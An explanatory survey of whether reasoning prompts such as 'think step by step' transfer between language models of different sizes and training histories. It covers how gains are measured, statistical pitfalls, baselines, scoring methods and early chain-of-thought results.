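# Whether step-by-step and other reasoning prompts transfer between language models of different sizes and training histories

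## What a reasoning instruction is, and what it means for one to transfer

A reasoning instruction is a phrase in a prompt (the text given to a language model) that tells the model how to work on a question. The best known is "think step by step". When this phrase follows an arithmetic word problem, the model usually writes out intermediate calculations before its answer, and the answer is more often right than without the phrase. Researchers call the written working a chain of thought, a term that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* for a series of reasoning steps leading to the final output.

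Researchers disagree about which models benefit from reasoning instructions. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) starts from two published findings that seem to contradict each other. One is that a chain of thought helps large models and hurts small ones. The other is that it most helps models that do not reason unprompted, which are often the older or smaller ones. Each finding could be true of the models it was tested on. An instruction's value depends on the model it is used with, and transfer is how much of that value remains when the instruction is used with a different model.

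### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply ends. What the model has already written therefore affects what it writes next. This is the usual explanation of why writing out the steps helps. Once "3 × 8 = 24" is in the text, later tokens can build on the 24, whereas a direct answer leaves no room for intermediate results. The content of the steps seems to matter too, since Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit when models wrote a row of dots instead. Because picking tokens usually involves some chance, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Accuracy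 is therefore often measured as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next token. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and each adjustment makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the result a base model and note that it is generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text, so when given only a question, it may answer or it may add a second question, because one question often follows another in exam papers and web forums.

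Developers then train the base model further, first on example exchanges and then often with rewards, which raise the probability of replies that people preferred or that a program could verify as correct. The result is a post-trained model, which most people know as a chatbot. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes a long chain of thought without being asked, so "Think step by step" asks it for something it already does. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its developer documentation, describes separate "reasoning tokens" that such a model generates while it works towards a response. In the newest models, users can no longer turn reasoning off. Thinking is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, where the model determines how much to think and the user can only set the effort, and Ariel and colleagues count three leading developers whose flagship models reject requests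 to switch reasoning off.

### Size and lineage

People usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, and size is the most common single number used to describe a model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Alibaba, describes models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. A model's lineage, or training history, is harder to express as a number. It consists of the developer's model family it belongs to, the text it was pretrained on, and the model its developer built it from.

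Two models can be the same size and nearly as accurate as each other, yet have been trained on very different text in very different proportions. Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3 Think 32B, for example, each have 32 billion parameters. The Qwen team trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, with some 30 trillion in a general first stage and about 5 trillion in a later "reasoning stage" that had more science, code and synthetic text. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens in this corpus, in the form of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Think 32B on roughly a sixth as many tokens, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) in *Olmo 3*. Yet a later version of the Olmo model scores 96.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Qwen3 32B scores 95.4%.

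Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected, often synthetic, data, which developers use to prepare a model for later training. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. The size of this stage varies widely between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of mid-training for SmolLM3, a small open model, against 5.93 trillion and 150 billion for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. (Both mid-training figures include the stage that teaches a model to handle long documents.) Mid-training is therefore about 29% of the total for SmolLM3 and 2.5% for Olmo 3. It matters for reasoning instructions because a phrase gets its effect from the training text in which it appeared. In *Base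 Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a nonsense phrase work about as well as "step by step" by editing mid-training text.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family does not always hold training history fixed. The Qwen team trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of the larger ones, so a small and a large Qwen3 model differ in post-training as well as parameter count. Olmo 3 allows the opposite comparison, in which post-training varies and the base model stays the same. Its developers made three kinds of post-trained model from one base: one that reasons at length, one that answers briefly, and one trained with rewards directly from the base model. Outsiders can make neither comparison for most commercial models because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, the companies that develop them seldom publish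 all of the model and the training procedure.

### Instruction, demonstration, template and cue

The table shows four ways to ask a model this made-up question: "A baker has 40 rolls, sells 3 bags of 8 and bakes 12 more. How many rolls are there now?" The answer is 28.

| How the question goes in | What accompanies it | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | "28", or some unrequested working, or (from a base model) another question about the baker |
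| With an instruction | "Think step by step", after the question | "Three bags of 8 are 24 rolls. 40 − 24 = 16. 16 + 12 = 28." |
| With demonstrations | Other questions before it, each with its solution written out | A solution laid out like the ones above it |
| With a prefilled opening | "Okay," as the first word of the reply | "let me work out the bags first. That is 24 rolls, so…" |

An instruction describes what the model should do, while a demonstration provides a few solved questions as a pattern to continue. The model tends to write out steps if those solutions include them, and to give only a final answer if they don't.

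A prefill is text that somebody writes at the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to older Claude models, the response "will continue from where the Assistant message leaves off". A cue is a prefill of only a token or two that changes how the model continues. The cues that Wang and colleagues found include a full stop followed by two line breaks and "Okay" for one base model, and "Alright," for another. Neither tells the model to reason or gives an example of reasoning. Prefilling can also be used to prevent a chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues write the opening of the final answer for the model, then let it generate at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room for one.

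Wang and colleagues use a formula that keeps these things apart. Let x be the prompt, c the opening of the reply and y the rest of it. Then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening, c, given the prompt, x, times the probability of the rest given both. Instructions and demonstrations change x, so they can change both factors. A cue leaves x unchanged and fixes c, so only the second factor still affects the reply. An instruction might therefore work on one model only because it makes a good opening more likely, and have no effect on a model that already opens its replies that way.

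The template is the fixed text and markers that surround every question before the model sees it. In a chatbot, it marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and users never see it. A base model doesn't require a template, but one can turn its continuation into an answer by making the question look like part of a conversation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes two templates that researchers use for this. The first describes an assistant who thinks and then answers, and it ends with the marker that opens the assistant's thinking. The second includes a request to reason step by step. Both contain a reasoning instruction, and the first also contains a prefill, so an experiment that swaps one for the other changes several things at once.

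*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) placed the most famous reasoning instruction, "Let's think step by step", after the "A:" that introduces the answer, so it was as much the model's own first sentence as a request. Ariel and colleagues put the same words at the end of the prompt, before the reply begins. Results from the two arrangements are often compared as if they concerned one technique, and perhaps they do, despite the difference in placement.

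### Same sign, same ranking, retained gain

Judging whether an instruction transfers requires measuring its effect on each model. A model's success rate is the share of attempts it gets right under one instruction on a fixed set of questions. The instruction's gain is that success rate minus the model's success rate under a stated baseline, in percentage points. In the invented figures below, the baseline is a request for the answer alone.

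| Prompt | Model A | Gain on A | Model B | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone (baseline) | 40% | – | 55% | – |
| "Think step by step" | 60% | +20 | 58% | +3 |
| "Solve it, then check the result" | 52% | +12 | 62% | +7 |
| "List what is known, then solve it" | 46% | +6 | 68% | +13 |

Every instruction helps both models, so all three transfer if transfer means that an instruction that helps one model also helps the other (same sign). But if it means that the best instruction for one model is also the best for the other (same ranking), transfer fails completely, because the order on B is the reverse of the order on A. Somebody who chose "think step by step" because it did best on A would gain 3 points by using it on B, and might be content. They would not find out that the listing instruction gains 10 points more unless they also tried it on B.

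The ranking of instructions can also transfer when their benefit does not. If the same three instructions, in the same order, changed the success rate of a model C by −1, −4 and −9 points, the ranking on A would hold exactly on C, but the right choice for C would be to use none of them. Neither kind of transfer implies the other, so a report that "the prompt generalises" is of little use unless it is clear which kind was checked.

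Retained gain is how much of a tuned prompt's improvement remains on a different model. A prompt is tuned by trying many wordings on one model and keeping the best. If "think step by step" had won such a search on model A, its 20-point gain there would have shrunk to 3 points on model B. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on one model usually still helped two others, but generally by less. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt with the largest gain on the model it was tuned on made five of seven other models worse.

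A prompt can work well and still retain little of its gain on another model. If a model already answers 95% of the questions correctly, no prompt can add more than 5 points, so one that added 20 points elsewhere must lose most of its gain there. Rankings can mislead too, because two instructions whose gains differ by half a point may change places by chance. The sign of the gain is the least demanding of the three measures and the easiest to establish, which is probably why it is also the least informative for choosing between instructions.

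In the invented table, A leads B by 2 points under "think step by step", but B leads A by 22 under the listing instruction, so a ranking of models made with a single instruction partly reflects how well each model suits that instruction. Retained gain matters when a team switches models, because the team needs to know whether to rewrite prompts it has spent weeks on. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide advises that some techniques work with every model, while different types of model may need different prompting. Developers also use one model, the generator, to write reasoning traces (chains of thought with their final answers) for training another model, the student. An instruction that suits the generator badly can reduce the yield, the share of traces that survive filtering, across a whole dataset.

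## How to measure an instruction's success rate on several models

Let s(m,i) be the success rate of model m under instruction i, and let i = 0 stand for the baseline. The gain is then

g(m,i) = s(m,i) − s(m,0)

and the interaction between models A and B is the difference between their gains:

g(A,i) − g(B,i) = [s(A,i) − s(A,0)] − [s(B,i) − s(B,0)]

The interaction is zero when an instruction raises both models' accuracy by the same number of points, even if one model is much more accurate than the other. In this invented example, a researcher tries one instruction on two models, using 200 questions and one answer per question.

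| | Right in the baseline | Right with the instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | +12 |
| Model B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | −2 |

The interaction is 14 points, so the instruction seems to suit A and not B. But another 200 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different percentages. The standard error expresses the typical size of that chance variation. For a success rate s on n questions it is √(s(1 − s)/n). An interaction combines four success rates, and if their errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add up:

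√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 200] ≈ 0.069

The interaction, which is the difference between the instruction's effects on models A and B, has a standard error of 6.9 points. The estimate is therefore barely two standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 27.6 points. The researcher can say that the instruction probably helps A more than B, but can't estimate precisely how much more.

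Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare when one model already scores near 100%. If an instruction raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 1.5 for both, but the interaction (the difference between the two gains) is 7 percentage points. If the instruction helps one model and harms the other, the interaction has the same sign whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Opposite effects are therefore better evidence of a real difference between the models than a smaller gain in one of them.

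### More questions and paired questions

With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval narrows to between 7.9 and 20.1. Pairing the results by question can also narrow the interval, without adding questions, because both models answered the same questions under both prompts and some questions are easy for nearly every model. The unpaired formula assumes that each of the four runs had its own set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question first and calculating the standard error from those differences.

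To measure an interaction, the researcher calculates (A with the instruction − A without) − (B with − B without) for each question, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose the instruction corrects 34 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones on model A, and corrects 18 and spoils 22 on model B. These counts give the percentages in the table. If the changes on A are unrelated to the changes on B, the paired standard error is 4.5 points. With the same 800 answers, the interaction is now 3.1 standard errors from zero.

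Detecting a small interaction still requires many questions. In Miller's worked example, an evaluation needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. With the counts above, the same formula gives about 1,800 questions for a 3-point gain on model A and about 3,500 for a 3-point interaction. GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, has 1,319 test questions, fewer than either requires.

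Asking each question several times helps too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from which questions are in a test from the noise from which answers a model samples. In paired comparisons, sampling noise was usually larger, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to reach significance with unpaired single answers. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Each additional answer helps less, however. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

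Ten paraphrases of one question share its difficulty, so they provide much less information than ten separate questions. MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, and when Miller grouped the translations of each question, the standard error nearly doubled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy of resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

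### Many instructions and an apparent winner

Suppose a researcher tries ten instructions on model A and none of them has any effect. With 200 questions, the paired standard error of each gain is about 3.3 points. The largest of ten independent chance errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the best-looking instruction will show a gain of about 5 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

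(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the 1.54 for ten candidates. (A further term covers any error that all the candidates share, such as an unlucky run of the baseline.) If half of the variance is real, the winner in this example still looks about 3.6 points better than it is.

The winner's curse can look like a failure to transfer. Suppose a researcher picks the instruction that scored best on model A, then measures it once on model B. The score on A is inflated because the instruction was selected partly for its luck there, while the score on B is unbiased. The gain therefore appears to shrink from A to B even if the true gain is the same on both. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction to the winner's confidence interval. It is simpler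 to measure the winner again on A, with fresh questions, before comparing the two models.

A table of ten instructions by eight models contains 280 interactions, one for each instruction and each of the 28 pairs of models. Even if none were real, about 14 would pass the usual 5% test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference among the six pairs in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In the same paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ before the correction, and three still did after it. With 280 tests, the correction requires an interaction to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero. The 14-point example fails this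 test with 200 questions, even when paired, and passes with 1,000.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

These calculations assume that the baseline, s(m,0), measures the model's success when it answers without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. If a model does reason there, its baseline already includes part of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain is too small.

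To find out how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks on which 28 of the models qualified. Each model answered every question in three ways: with "Let's think step by step", with a request for the final answer without any working (the requested baseline), and with the answer already begun for it and a limit of 16 further tokens (the forced baseline). They repeated this under 24 randomly drawn templates, which varied the wording and layout of the prompt, and averaged each model's gain across the templates.

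Let w be the share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens. On average, w was 43% on each of the two mathematics sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but it ranged from 0% to 100% across models on GSM8K. Some long answers only restated the question. A language model judge found a reasoning step in 63%, 68% and 44% of the long answers on the three benchmarks, and in at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions.

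In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in six other widely used models. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out an inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Models wrote out inferences least often on yes-or-no questions and most often on open-ended ones, so the problem is probably smaller on multiple-choice tests.

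Since w varies so much, the choice of baseline changes which models seem to benefit. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed the answer for about a fifth of the pairs (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, the answer also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. The percentages are rough because five families are a small sample. Resampling whole families gave an interval of 10% to 39% for GSM8K.

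The study also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, "think step by step" raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. The smaller gain doesn't show that strong models no longer benefit from writing out their reasoning, because Qwen4-Max often did so even when asked for the answer alone. It gave long answers to 79% of the questions under that request, and every one of its long answers that the judge read on the two mathematics sets contained a reasoning step.

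A simple correction follows. Let C be the accuracy with a chain of thought and F the forced accuracy. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain against it is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Across the panel on MATH-500, multiplying each forced-baseline gain by 1 − w cut the number of misordered pairs from 84 to 24 (of 406). On GSM8K the number fell only from 83 to 48. Measuring w requires no answer key, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on mathematics.

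The correction failed on the held-out final test, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The two baselines still ordered 21% of model pairs differently. Many correct answers are long names, so an answer of more than 16 tokens often contains no reasoning, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of these longer answers. The median gain from a chain of thought was also only 0.7 points, so tiny differences were enough to reorder the models.

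The forced baseline, in which researchers begin the model's answer for it, can change something other than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote out any working when asked for the answer alone, but it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers began its answer and 36.2% when they did not. The requested baseline, in which the model is simply asked for the answer alone, depends heavily on how the request is worded. On GSM8K, the share of responses that contained working (w) was 100% with no instruction about working and still 33% with a flat prohibition. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across these wordings.

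The sensible baseline is the one that matches how people will use the model. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models and will ask the others for a bare answer. When requested-baseline gains were the relevant ones, choosing that third by forced-baseline gains instead lost the team 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 9 on GSM8K. A team that doesn't yet know how it will deploy its models can split its trial equally between the two baselines. On all four benchmarks, this limited the worst-case loss better than using either baseline alone.

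### Whether larger models gain more

The dispute over which models benefit looks different once the baseline is stated. Ariel and colleagues studied eight series of models, each containing models of different sizes from the same developer and generation. They checked whether the gain from "think step by step" rose with the number of parameters within each series.

| | Rose with size, requested baseline | Rose with size, forced baseline |
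|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 series | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The claim that larger models gain more holds on BIG-Bench Hard and fails on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 the result depends on the baseline. The older claim that a chain of thought hurts small models has less support. The smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and baseline.

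Comparing models by accuracy instead of size gives a different result. More accurate models do seem to benefit more from the instruction, at least on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, but much of this pattern doesn't appear under the requested baseline. On MATH-500, each additional point of baseline accuracy went with a gain about 1.07 points larger under the forced baseline, but only 0.03 points larger under the requested one. On GSM8K, the corresponding slopes were 0.34 and −0.32. These slopes clearly differ from each other, though neither clearly differs from zero.

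The two analyses of MATH-500 partly disagree, since the requested baseline favours the claim about size but flattens the slope for accuracy. The slopes are probably the better guide, because there are only eight series and a count of rises ignores how large each rise was. Size also predicts w badly. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gave long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions and its 8-billion-parameter model to 27%, but a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters gave almost none.

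### Stable rankings of models

Ariel and colleagues also found that the order of models stayed largely the same across templates. Under the same baseline, any two of their random templates gave the same order for 92 to 96% of model pairs on the three main benchmarks and 87% on HotpotQA. If each template affected each model in an unrelated way, changing the template would have scrambled the order. This is good evidence that the gain from "think step by step" is a fairly stable property of a model, and that a researcher can rank models by it without testing every layout.

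Models share preferences among instructions only if the instructions rank in the same order within each model. Even if two templates rank the models in the same order, that is not evidence of shared preferences. In the invented gains below, both templates rank the three models identically, but the better template is not the same for all three.

| | Gain under template 1 | Gain under template 2 | Better template |
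|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +13 | 2 |
| Model B | +30 | +28 | 1 |
| Model C | +50 | +52 | 2 |

The order of the models stays the same across templates because their gains are 20 points apart and changing the template shifts them by only 2 or 3. Gains in the real panel were also widely spread, so the order could be nearly the same across templates regardless of which template works slightly better for each model.

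All 24 templates also used the same reasoning instruction, "Let's think step by step". Rewording that sentence in four ways changed the order of fewer than 2% of model pairs, so close synonyms seem interchangeable for ranking models. The experiment did not test whether an instruction with different content, such as "list what is known, then solve it", would rank the models in the same order.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ranked prompt templates separately for each model, though it did not compare reasoning instructions. It tested 15 open models with 100 templates on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The models' rankings agreed poorly in every subject, so no set of templates was best for the models in general. Even so, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first among the models with every template. The small table above shows the same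 pattern, with a stable order of models but no shared order of templates.

### Strict and lenient scoring

A success rate also depends on what counts as a right answer. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, for instance inside a box, while lenient scoring also accepts correct answers in other formats. An instruction can raise a strict score just by making the model follow the format. Ariel and colleagues placed five solved examples before BIG-Bench Hard questions. The requested-baseline score rose by 21.7 points under strict scoring but by only 1.4 under lenient scoring, so most of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the box.

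Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of models to prompts comes from how replies are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and scored most of the replies twice, first with a conventional automatic method and then with a language model that judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the same four models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 under the conventional method to 0.92 under the judge. The two methods agreed on MATH, whose conventional scorer already recognises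 equivalent mathematical expressions, so a carefully written scoring program can do as well as a judge.

This is strong evidence about averages on those tests, but it doesn't settle the dispute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the same four models only to 0.50. Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and on GPQA only 52% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates (68% on MATH). So the prompt affected which questions the model got right even when the total hardly changed. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o 100 times on each GPQA question and found that replacing "I order you" with "Please" changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, though these changes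 cancelled out over the whole set.

Besides misreading formats, the conventional method scored the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, without using a written reply. Part of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from measuring different behaviour. A judge's ratings can also depend on its prompt, because the judge is itself a language model. When Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded instructions for rating free-form replies, the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them. Matching a reply to a known answer is easier, so Hua and colleagues' judge is probably more consistent.

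*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reviews work that takes the opposite view, in which the prompt is part of the evaluation and researchers should report how results vary across formats. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the better scoring method depends on the purpose. If a program will read a model's output in deployment, strict scoring is right to count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. Lenient scoring is better for testing whether an instruction improves reasoning. A scoring artefact can't explain the baseline effect that Ariel and colleagues found, because switching baselines still reversed 87 of 406 pairs on GSM8K, 80 of 406 on MATH-500 and 85 of 378 on BIG-Bench Hard under lenient scoring.

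### One answer, several answers and sampling settings

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank instructions differently. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, one instruction might make a model always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while another gives it a 30% chance on every question. The first instruction has the higher pass@1, 50% against 30%, but its pass@10 is still 50%, while the second's is 97%. Pass@1 is the relevant measure when a user reads a single reply, and pass@k is relevant when there is a way to pick out the right answer from several, as when a team generates training data and filters it.

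Some uses require a model to be right nearly every time. Meincke and colleagues scored the same 100 attempts per question against several thresholds. When GPT-4o had to be right on all 100 attempts, it barely beat random guessing under most prompts, but it did much better when it needed only 51. An instruction that makes a model more consistent could therefore help by the stricter standard without improving pass@10, which requires only one correct answer in ten attempts.

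Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one. Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier results, but Miller advises against this because it can change the quantity being measured. In his example, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, so it averages two thirds. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes one and the rest become zero, which raises the average to three quarters. The effect may be small in practice. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero, the average gain changed by less than a point under both baselines.

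The limit on output length can greatly change the measured success rate. A reply that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, which penalises instructions that produce long reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models on MATH-500 with their built-in reasoning modes. Average accuracy was 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens, but 51.7% when they cut the same outputs at 3,072 tokens.

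### Estimating many prompts cheaply

It makes sense to average an instruction's success rate over several paraphrases, because a single wording represents the instruction poorly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the paraphrases to keep the task, answer format, scoring and amount of reasoning the same. For example, "think step by step" could be reworded as "work through this one step at a time" but not as "answer briefly". Averaging reduces the random effect of wording but not the effect of choices that stay fixed, such as the temperature or scoring method, which a researcher has to vary and report separately. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly splits the variation in a model's scores into question difficulty, prompt effects and randomness across repeated runs, and treats its estimate of the prompt effects as an upper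 bound.

Running every paraphrase on every question soon becomes expensive. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which pupils of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. Here the prompts take the place of the pupils. The probability that prompt i gets a right answer on question j is

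1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)])

where θᵢ expresses how good the prompt is and βⱼ how hard the question is. The procedure spreads the available runs evenly over prompts and questions, fits the θ and β values to the results, and predicts the missing answers. Suppose a prompt has been right on 12 of the 20 questions it was tried on, and the fitted model predicts 55% on the other 180. Its estimated success rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 55% = 55.5%. The 20 answers alone would have given 60%, with a standard error of 11 points.

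On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. They needed few runs to estimate the middle of the distribution and more to estimate the accuracy of the best and worst templates. They also used the method to search for the best template by repeatedly dropping the least promising ones, and found better templates than an existing search method did.

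In its simplest form, however, the formula gives each prompt a single quality, θ, for all questions. A reasoning instruction can help on arithmetic and harm on simple recall, which one θ cannot represent, so each type of question needs its own fit. Each model also needs a separate fit, and estimates of how an instruction's effect differs between two models (the interactions) combine the errors of both fits. The method suits a first pass that reduces a hundred candidates to ten, which are then measured in full.

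### A protocol for a table of instructions by models

1. Fix the questions, about 1,000 of them or more, and set half aside. Use one half to select instructions and the other to report their success rates.
2. Write about four paraphrases of each instruction and sample one answer per question with each paraphrase. This averages over wording and sampling chance at once, with no extra calls.
3. Run both the requested and the forced baseline on every model, and report w. For a model that doesn't allow its reply to be started, report the exact request for a direct answer, and w with it.
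4. Use the temperature and output limit of the intended use, and report how many replies reached the limit.
5. Score every reply strictly and leniently. (Where no answer key exists, agreement among a model's own answers can serve as a rough substitute.)
6. For each cell of the table, give the success rate, the gain and its standard error. Calculate interactions question by question, and resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to a question together.
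7. Test first whether the table as a whole shows more interaction than chance would produce. Only then look at single pairs of models, with a correction for the number of pairs and instructions.

Filling the table takes 384,000 replies if ten instructions and two baselines are each tested on eight models, with four answers to each of 1,000 questions. Ariel and colleagues used 556,708 replies for each of their larger models.

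## The same instruction given to many post-trained models

The simplest way to study transfer is to give the same prompt to several models. Researchers have done this since 2022, first with worked examples and soon afterwards with single-sentence prompts. The early studies mixed post-trained models with base models, partly because few developers had yet released both kinds.

### Size and family in the first results

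Wei and colleagues put the same eight solved arithmetic problems before every question. The solutions included the steps in one condition and gave only the answers in the other. These are some of their results on GSM8K, with presumed sizes for the GPT-3 models because OpenAI did not publish them.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
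| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. The gain rises with size within each model family, but size predicts it poorly across families. PaLM and LaMDA both come from Google, yet the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained more than twice as much as a LaMDA model over twice its size.

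On other tests, the demonstrations raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they raised the score of UL2, a Google model with only 20 billion parameters, from 34.2% to 51.4%, but lowered the largest GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, the largest LaMDA lost 4.9 points, while the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models each gained about 11. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that the gains "did not transfer perfectly among models", and suggest that pretraining data and architecture may be the reason.

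The finding that a chain of thought hurts small models needs careful interpretation. The smallest GPT-3 fell from 2.2% to 0.5% on GSM8K, a difference of about 22 questions out of 1,319. On AQuA, the smallest LaMDA fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. The researchers also observed that small models often repeated the same text or never reached a conclusion.

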